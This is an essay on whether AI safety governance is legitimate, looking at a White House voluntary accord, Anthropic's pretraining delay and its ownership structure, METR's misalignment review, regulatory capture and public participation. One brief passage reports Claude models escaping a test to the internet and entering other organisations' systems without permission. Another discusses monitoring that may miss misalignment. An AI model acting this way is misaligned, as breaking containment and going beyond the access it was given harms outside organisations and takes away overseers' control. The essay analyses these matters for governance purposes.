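The governance of AI safety is legitimate if the people it affects have a say in it, outsiders can check how companies and officials make decisions, and those decisions prevent harm. The United States relies mainly on voluntary promises by companies. Some are useful, but the public had little say in them and can't easily check whether companies keep them.

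*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of "legitimate". An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does. A court can have the right to decide a case even when most people hate the ruling, and a company can be popular without having any right to put people in danger. Surveys measure only public belief. This is a particular problem with AI companies, because their very persuasive chatbots might win them acceptance they don't deserve.

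### Input, throughput and output

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf described two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from who has a say, and output legitimacy from how well decisions work. Vivien Schmidt (2013) added throughput legitimacy, which comes from how institutions make decisions, including how openly, competently and accountably they do so.

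Schmidt argues that input (people's say in decisions) and output (the results of policy) can partly make up for each other. An unelected central bank, for instance, can keep public support by holding inflation low. Good procedures can't make up for a lack of either. Bad procedures undermine both, because if officials take bribes, people have reason to doubt that their votes mattered and that the policy is any good.

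Good results do less to make up for the lack of a public say in AI safety than in central banking, because people can observe inflation but not the disasters a company has avoided. A company that runs a 1 percent risk of disaster each year has about a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without one, so a decade without a disaster is weak evidence that the company is safe. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a good result, including how much risk is acceptable in return for faster medical research. If the company decides this, its results are being judged by a standard it set for itself.

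### A voluntary accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord describes four layers of control. Under the accord, companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team, and then an outside auditor, should check that this monitoring works. A committee of independent board members should receive reports from all three and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

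The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31, and to put minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no stated deadline for finishing their work.

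The accord has some input legitimacy, because voters elected the president who signed it. But Congress didn't vote on it, and the other signatories were the companies it covers. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord creates no new legal requirements, although the Federal Trade Commission can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception.

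The accord's procedures are better than nothing, since a company that has to hire an auditor will find it harder to ignore a known problem. However, each company hires its own auditor, which made auditors more lenient in other industries. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the government task force that oversees the accord, is a former managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, which helped fund the super PAC network Leading the Future. His background is useful for the job, but it is also a good reason to make the task force's dealings with companies public.

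It's too early to judge the accord's results. The accord followed failures that included four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test and got into other organizations' systems without permission. In 2027, the share of such incidents that companies caught before an outsider noticed would be a more informative measure of the accord than the total, because better monitoring finds more incidents.

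The government also reviews advanced models before wide release, under a voluntary framework that supports an executive order from June. In September, 28 organizations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that some details may have to stay secret, but says the government must disclose the standards and how the process works. It adds that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could give them an advantage over smaller competitors.

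Dickinson warns that when formal rulemaking becomes too slow, agencies fall back on guidance and informal enforcement, which are less transparent and less accountable. He gives this as a reason not to write special rules for each technology. But voluntary deals have the same weakness. The White House didn't have to invite public comments on the accord, whereas an agency generally would have to for a binding rule.

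### Who decides how fast Anthropic goes

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January. According to a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Anthropic had decided to require better security and alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend) than it had at the time. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the decision and that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

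Anthropic needs much less public authority to stop than to start again. A carmaker needs nobody's permission to launch a car late, and delaying a model likewise mostly affects the company and its customers. But going ahead with a dangerous model puts people at risk who never bought anything from the company. Legitimacy will be harder to establish in January, when Anthropic will decide for itself whether its own standard has been met.

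The delay probably made little difference to safety on its own. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because a delay can set one company back a lot while its competitors and its own smaller experiments continue. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after an earlier Anthropic slowdown that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing," not "ad hoc decisions to slow down."

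Anthropic went public on November 19, but its new shareholders have almost no control over such decisions. Fortune described the structure in October. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own company stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders own a company that holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. They lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days.

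Anthropic's governance structure has the advantage of protecting safety decisions from investors who want faster growth, but it doesn't make those decisions more democratic. The public doesn't elect the trustees or the founders, and shareholders could do little if the founders became reckless. The company's trust is the main check, but Anthropic can amend the trust's powers. Outsiders could judge the trust better if it published its reasons whenever it approved or blocked an important safety decision.

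### A review with missing evidence

In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that as of July its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

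METR, an outside group, could examine Anthropic's claim and publish such harsh criticism, which is a good sign for throughput legitimacy. But the public version left out examples that had led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so readers can't tell how much weaker it is.

There may be good reasons to withhold such examples, since a description of what the monitoring misses could help an attacker or a misaligned model that came across it. But people outside Anthropic then have to rely on METR's judgment of how serious the problem is, and METR depends on Anthropic for access. A cross-party legislative committee could examine the withheld evidence in private, as Spain's does with official secrets. METR and Anthropic could also publish a list of what they left out, with a reason for each item.

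The review is also a warning about output legitimacy. If the models are safe mainly because they are weak, their good record so far doesn't show that the company could control stronger ones.

### The case for leaving it to experts and companies

The most common argument for letting experts or companies decide is that political institutions are too slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. The first duties for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act took effect more than four years after the Commission first proposed the law. Meanwhile, AI development is getting faster. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping.

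Companies also know things that officials don't. They see how a model behaves during a training run and can stop the run within minutes. Some information is dangerous to share, such as how to steal a model or get around its safeguards, and putting all of it in one government office would create a tempting target for spies.

Another argument is that governments may abuse the power to decide which models are safe. The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic shows why companies might fear a regulator who answers to the president. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* says one can question whether anybody should have absolute control over something as powerful as AI, and suggests aiming for "a modicum of order" instead.

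Supporters of public control have fairly good replies to the first three arguments. Legislatures can set the goal and leave the technical details to specialists. In an emergency, a company could be free to stop a training run at once but need outside approval to restart it. Inspectors with security clearances already examine nuclear plants without publishing the plans. The fear of abuse is harder to answer, because giving the power to an independent regulator rather than the White House would reduce the risk, but no design would eliminate it.

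### The case for public authority

The argument from consent is that expertise can't settle how much risk other people should bear. Suppose a new model would help doctors save 40,000 lives a month, and a two-month delay would cut the chance of an accident that kills 10 million people from 2 percent to 1 percent. The delay would lead to 80,000 deaths and prevent 100,000 on average. Experts can improve these estimates, but they have no special authority to decide whether 80,000 nearly certain deaths matter as much as a small chance of a far larger disaster, or whether sick people should bear the harm of a delay that protects everyone else.

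A separate argument is that governments are more accountable than companies. Voters can remove a government that takes foolish risks, while customers who dislike an AI company's risks can only stop buying its products, which doesn't protect them from an accident. Companies also have conflicts of interest, because the people who judge whether a model is safe enough usually gain from releasing it. Investors didn't punish Anthropic for caution, as its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay. But a single day's price has many causes, and the pressure to release could be much stronger if the company were losing customers.

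Even companies that want to slow down may need a government to make it possible. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem. Suppose two companies each earn $8 billion if both slow down and $5 billion if both race. If only one races, it earns $10 billion and the other earns $2 billion. Each company earns more by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if both slowed down than if both raced. An agreement between them to slow down could break antitrust law, but a government rule that binds both would solve the problem.

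Amodei draws a similar conclusion in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes legislation that includes risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control over the pace of development at the most advanced companies. He still opposes a complete pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely.

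Defenders of company discretion can reply that voters often give only weak consent to AI rules. Few people choose a president because of AI policy, and a government that wins an election on the economy hasn't really asked voters about model testing. The same is true of most regulation, including safety rules for aircraft and medicines. Elections still give officials a reason to care about failures and let the public replace them, even though winning one doesn't show that voters approve of each rule.

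Those who favor expert control and those who favor public control disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly have different decisions in mind. Companies and experts are better placed to choose tests and respond to an emergency. The public has a much stronger claim to set the level of acceptable risk, decide who may judge it, and insist on seeing the test results.

### Do safety arguments serve the companies?

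Some critics of companies that warn about the dangers of AI argue that safety rules protect big companies from competition. Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that regulation in the name of AI safety is at serious risk of capture. If every developer had to pay $5 million a year for audits, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05 percent of it on them, while a startup with $20 million would spend 25 percent.

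The other accusation is that companies use safety work to put off binding rules. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies' own evaluations and alignment methods can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. The accord fits this concern fairly well. According to Basu, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated it as finishing the job, whereas Amodei called it only "a start."

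These accusations imply opposite behavior. Companies would push for strict laws if they wanted safety rules to keep out rivals, but would oppose such laws if they were using safety work to avoid rules. Different companies may be doing different things, but if critics count both support for a law and opposition to it as evidence of capture, nothing could disprove their theory.

Anthropic attracts much of this suspicion. An analysis on a Fudan University website argues that the company has built a safety narrative that strengthens its market position. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that Anthropic's earlier proposal for a global slowdown was sincere and said Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead" (Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). The delay, though short, is some evidence against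 his view.

A rule that benefits a company financially may still be good for the public. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that both Baptists and bootleggers supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because they could sell more illegal liquor. The bootleggers' profits don't show whether the ban was a good idea. Similarly, Amodei wants the US to keep its limits on exports of AI technology to China. This would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and it might also make the world safer.

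By the strict test, a company has captured policy if its efforts moved the policy away from the public interest. The table lists evidence that would help apply this test to AI safety rules.

| Evidence | Suggests private advantage | Suggests public benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears most of the cost | Small competitors | The company itself and other leaders |
| Private lobbying | Weakens a rule the company praises in public | Matches its public position |
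| Use of voluntary promises | The company cites them as a reason not to pass a law | The company asks lawmakers to make them binding |
| Change of circumstances | Support ends when the rule begins to hurt | Support continues |
| Independent estimates | The rule prevents little harm for its cost | The rule prevents a lot of harm |

The first four rows are mainly about the company's motives, and only the last is directly about the public. A company can support a good or bad rule whether its motives are selfish or sincere.

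Applying the table to SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, gives a fairly reassuring answer. Anthropic supported the law, which puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million and so spares the startups that Metcalf would expect it to hurt. But many of its requirements were close to what large companies already did voluntarily, so it may also have required little new from Anthropic. A law with the speed limits Amodei now proposes would be a harder test, because it would restrict the companies in the lead, including his own.

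### Has public input changed anything?

Surveys suggest that most Americans want AI safety rules but doubt both the companies that build AI and the government that would regulate it. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80 percent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. The Pew Research Center (2025) found that 59 percent had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Among the AI experts Pew surveyed, the figures were 55 and 53 percent.

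These survey answers are weak guides to particular policies. People can easily support safety in a survey that doesn't mention a rule's drawbacks, and those who have never thought about a subject may change their answers after an hour's discussion. Citizens' assemblies try to solve this by choosing people at random, giving them time and information, and asking them to work out recommendations together.

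Belgium held such an assembly on AI in early 2024. Sixty randomly chosen residents met over three weekends and sent the government nine main messages about how Europe should handle the technology. The EU's negotiators had already reached their compromise on the AI Act in December 2023, so the assembly came too late to affect its main terms.

The best-documented trial by a company is Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, from 2023. The company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on one another's. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a set of principles, which overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own set but put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility.

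Anthropic then trained one model on each set. The two performed about equally well on language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias. However, the researchers chose the first statements, removed some contributions and decided how to combine the rest, so they still had a lot of influence over the result.

The trial did change one decision. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle about respecting disability rights that came from this research. The company has since replaced that list of principles with a new document. OpenAI went a little further in 2025, when it surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. Most of their views agreed with its existing guidelines, and it made some changes where they didn't. In both cases the company chose the questions and decided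 which answers to accept.

Neither exercise let people decide whether to build a more powerful model, how quickly, or with how much risk. The public has had the most influence over how chatbots should talk and the least over decisions that could hurt people who never use them. Taiwan's 2024 assembly on fraudulent advertising had a clearer effect, because its proposals contributed to a law. Some local votes on data centers were binding too, but they weren't about model safety.

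The US government shows little sign of copying Taiwan. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (Reber, 2025) reports that such assemblies are mostly European and that senior US officials showed little interest in them under either Trump or Biden. Reber also criticizes digital tools billed as democratic that offer only a better survey, which he calls an "engineers' democracy."

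Farrell and Han (2025), in *AI and Democratic Publics*, doubt that citizens' assemblies are the right model. They argue that AI companies fund research on assemblies partly because assemblies fit an engineer's idea of politics, in which reasonable people combine their opinions and find the best answer. In real politics, groups with conflicting interests compete and bargain repeatedly. Unlike a union or a patients' association, a randomly chosen assembly disbands after a few weekends and can't punish a government that ignores it.

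Their example of a better process is the US system for deciding who receives a donated kidney. Doctors and scientists dominated the early debate about its algorithm, but patients and donors' families gained a place in it. The groups argued for about ten years and reached a compromise that most could accept. Because they kept meeting, they learned to work together despite their disagreements.

Ten years is too long for a company that plans to train its next model in January. A permanent council with members from unions, patients' groups, security experts and consumer organizations could respond within weeks, because the groups wouldn't have to start from nothing each time. It could also include some randomly chosen citizens. The council would need a right to a public answer, since otherwise the company could ignore its advice. Researchers could test whether the advice had any effect by comparing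 the company's written plan beforehand with what the company did afterwards.

### People who have no vote

About 96 percent of the world's population lives outside the United States, and most of these people have no say in how the US governs AI, though a serious AI accident could affect them as much as it affects Americans. Some philosophers, including Robert Goodin (2007), argue that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Taken literally, the principle would be impossible to apply, since almost any important decision affects somebody abroad. But it still suggests that US elections alone can't fully justify risks that American companies impose on the whole world.

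The Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries found that a median of 37 percent trusted the US to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53 percent for the EU and 27 percent for China. The survey measures whether people accept a regulator, not whether it has the right to rule, but the results give other governments a reason to want their own rules.

International agreements could give them some influence, but recent ones have moved away from binding commitments. The declaration from the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi stresses "industry-led voluntary measures," while the 2023 Bletchley Declaration focused more on safety (MeriTalk). At the summit, the US delegation spoke of "the rejection of global governance" in favor of national control over AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

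A democratic argument for the US position is that a global regulator would be even further from voters than a national one, and autocratic governments would help run it. Countries that want protection can also pass their own laws. But a national law can't stop a model trained elsewhere from causing harm across borders, and national control is much less useful to a country that has neither its own advanced AI companies nor a large market. The EU can demand safety tests from a company that wants to sell to 450 million people, but Zambia's market is too small for it to do the same.

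A duty to report serious incidents to every affected country would be a modest improvement and wouldn't require a world regulator. The US has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. China is included because it has powerful AI of its own, but countries with the least influence over AI companies would still have to learn about an accident from the news.
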